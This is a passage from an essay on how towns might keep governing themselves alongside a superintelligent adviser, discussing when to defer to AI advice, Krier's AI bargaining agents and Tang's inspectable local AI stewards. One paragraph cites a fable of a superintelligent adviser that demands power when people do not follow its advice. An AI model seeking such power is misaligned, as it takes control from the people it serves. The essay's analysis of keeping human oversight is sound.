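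If the council forms its own view, it will disagree with the adviser in about twelve cases in a hundred, and the adviser will be right in ten of them. If the council follows its own view in a quarter of these disagreements, chosen at random, it will make four mistakes in a hundred cases, two more than if it had always deferred. Rejecting advice helps only if the council is right more than half the times it does so. That is hard to achieve, since most of the bail judges who overruled an algorithm were less accurate than the algorithm.

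Even with a much better adviser, rejecting advice would lead to only slightly more extra mistakes. If the adviser erred once in a thousand decisions, a council that rejected a quarter of the advice it disagreed with would make about 2.5 extra mistakes per hundred decisions, compared with 2 before. The extra mistakes can't exceed the town's own error rate, because a council that rejects advice does no worse than it would have done without any.

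The council could also keep in practice by writing down its decision before reading the advice, comparing the two, and then choosing. That way it would avoid acting on most of its mistakes. But people who expect to defer in the end may not try very hard at the exercise, as happens with subordinates who expect their boss to overrule them.

An adviser may not remain only an adviser. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) tells a fable about a superintelligent adviser that demands power when people fail to follow its advice exactly. A human central authority could make the same argument without malice. Each time people rejected a recommendation and the result was bad, this would look like evidence for letting the adviser decide.

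A town could also choose the aim and leave the means to the AI. For example, it might spend a fixed sum on buses, and the AI might find three timetables that would cost the same as the present one.

| Timetable | Homes near a stop | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 75 percent | 20 minutes |
| A | 60 percent | 8 minutes |
| B | 80 percent | 12 minutes |
| C | 95 percent | 20 minutes |

The AI has improved on what the town could do, since B is better than the present timetable on both counts. But it can't determine whether B is better than C without information about how much the town cares about people in outlying streets. The town is the right body to make that choice, and it gives up no efficiency by doing so.

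Aims and means are rarely so easy to separate. Timetable C might reach 95 percent of homes by sending buses past a primary school, and parents would realise only then that quiet streets were one of their aims. The town therefore needs to see the means before it settles the aim, and to be free to change it afterwards. The town also depends on whoever draws up the list of timetables. If the AI left out C because few towns choose it, residents would not know that it had been an option.

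Choosing aims also gives people less practice in governing than Tocqueville had in mind. In his New England, the state required every town to have a school, and the townspeople learned to govern by working out how to build it, pay for it and supervise it. A town that only picks from a list of bus timetables keeps its power over what matters most to it, but it learns little about running buses.

### Bargaining agents and local stewards

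Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* proposes moving many decisions below the town level, to individuals. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and writes in a personal capacity. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining took little time and money, a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute without a regulator. Bargaining among thousands of people has always taken too much of both, so governments impose rules instead. Krier expects personal AI agents to change that. An agent informed of a child's asthma would set a price for letting a diesel truck into the street, and the truck's agent would pay it or take another route. In an emergency, the neighbours' agents could drop the price to zero.

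Krier is too optimistic about honesty. In his example, a developer needs every homeowner's consent. Each owner privately gives the lowest sum she would accept, and software makes the developer a single offer at a common price. Krier says nobody gains by exaggerating, because it doesn't raise their payment. But if three owners would accept $10,000, $20,000 and $30,000, and the developer would pay up to $120,000 in total, the lowest common price that satisfies everyone is $30,000. If the third owner claims $35,000, the price becomes $35,000 each, the developer still agrees, and she is $5,000 better off. Krier would discourage this by charging people who name high prices, but the difficulty is the one Myerson and Satterthwaite found, and faster bargaining doesn't remove it.

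Krier says agents can't settle whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet. Somebody must decide that before anyone can bargain, and he calls it a collective choice because it affects who ends up richer. A poor farmer who needs cash may sell the right to clean air cheaply to a rich factory. Krier also keeps a state that enforces contracts and forbids catastrophic risks, and he admits that this state can break its own promises. His proposal therefore leaves a town fewer questions to vote on, but the town or the nation must still decide some of the hardest.

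His agents answer to the people they act for, which is an advantage over a centre. But they would also make many decisions in a split second, based on what they had learned about their owners. Someone whose agent handles every dispute about noise never has to talk to the neighbours. *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes a trial that the Cosmos Institute planned for June 2026 in a pop-up village in California, with about 150 people on site at a time. Every attendee staying more than a day could have an agent that would suggest dinners and negotiate community decisions. People who choose to spend a month in such a village would probably reach agreement more easily than the residents of an ordinary town.

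Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, wants AI to help people talk to one another instead of talking for them. Tang (2026) described how Taiwan had brought citizens together to decide what to do about scam advertisements that impersonated real people. Of the participants, 85 percent endorsed the main recommendations and the rest said they could live with them. Within a year, such advertisements had fallen by 94 percent, which Tang credits to giving people a voice and not to a better filter. The fall doesn't establish this, because the recommendations were concrete enough to enforce and a ministry might have achieved the same fall by imposing the same rules. The clearer gain is that nearly everyone accepted the rules, and that this was achieved for a whole country, not a town.

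Tang and Caroline Green extend the idea in a project called Civic AI. Each neighbourhood, school or union would have its own AI, "a bounded local steward, not a universal governor", which its members could inspect, challenge and shut down. They call it a *kami*, which the University of Oxford's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* describes as a Shinto spirit that watches over a particular piece of land. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) also favours local stewards, and adds that people should be able to leave with what is theirs and that every answer should show its sources. Lehrer and de Quesada Covey (2026), in *AI Needs a Grange*, use the American agrarian movement as a model for letting communities make the important decisions about AI.

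These proposals give the town an adviser that works for it and not for the ministry, which Mill's arrangement lacked. A system that does only a few jobs is easier to supervise than a general one, but it would also know less than a superintelligence. A town could ask its steward to consult the superintelligence and check the answer. But the power to shut a steward down is of little use to a town that can't manage for a week without it.

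### Mistakes that somebody could have prevented

All these arrangements let a town choose badly when a better answer is available, and the people who suffer may not be the ones who chose. If a council rejects the best way of teaching reading, the children read worse, and the experience its members gain in government is a poor defence of that choice.

Hospitals face a similar choice when they train surgeons. They accept somewhat slower or clumsier operations so that there will be surgeons later, but they keep a senior surgeon in the room and start trainees on simpler operations than heart surgery. A country could treat its towns the same way. Councils would decide about buses, parks and opening hours, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, while binding standards would cover drinking water. If a council rejected advice that affected individuals, it could let them follow the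 advice themselves, so that parents could still use the better reading lessons at home.

The comparison with surgeons holds only if the country will need people who can govern. A hospital with a flawless surgical robot would have little reason to train surgeons, and the people in control of the robot could judge it by whether patients recover and could stop using it. But people need to know something about governing to judge whether a superintelligent centre is still governing well, and to replace it they would have to do the job themselves. Practice is therefore valuable partly as insurance, and a town that decides for itself accepts two extra mistakes in a hundred to get it.

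A superintelligence would make the mistakes of local government much more visible than they are now. Tocqueville noticed that as a people becomes more enlightened, it loses patience with such mistakes and gives up on local government too soon. Each year, a superintelligence could publish a list of every town's mistakes, with the cost of each one and the right decision, but it could not give a comparable figure for what the residents had learned.

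Better knowledge would also shrink what Mill left towns to decide. He let them mismanage their own interests but not harm anyone else's, and in 1861 few people could trace the effects of a town's decisions far. A superintelligence could show that a ban on new flats raises rents in the next town, and that poor schools reduce the whole country's tax revenue thirty years later. If any traceable harm to outsiders let the centre intervene, a town would have almost nothing left to decide. The law would have to set a minimum size for harms that count, or require the town to pay for them, as Krier's truck pays for its fumes.
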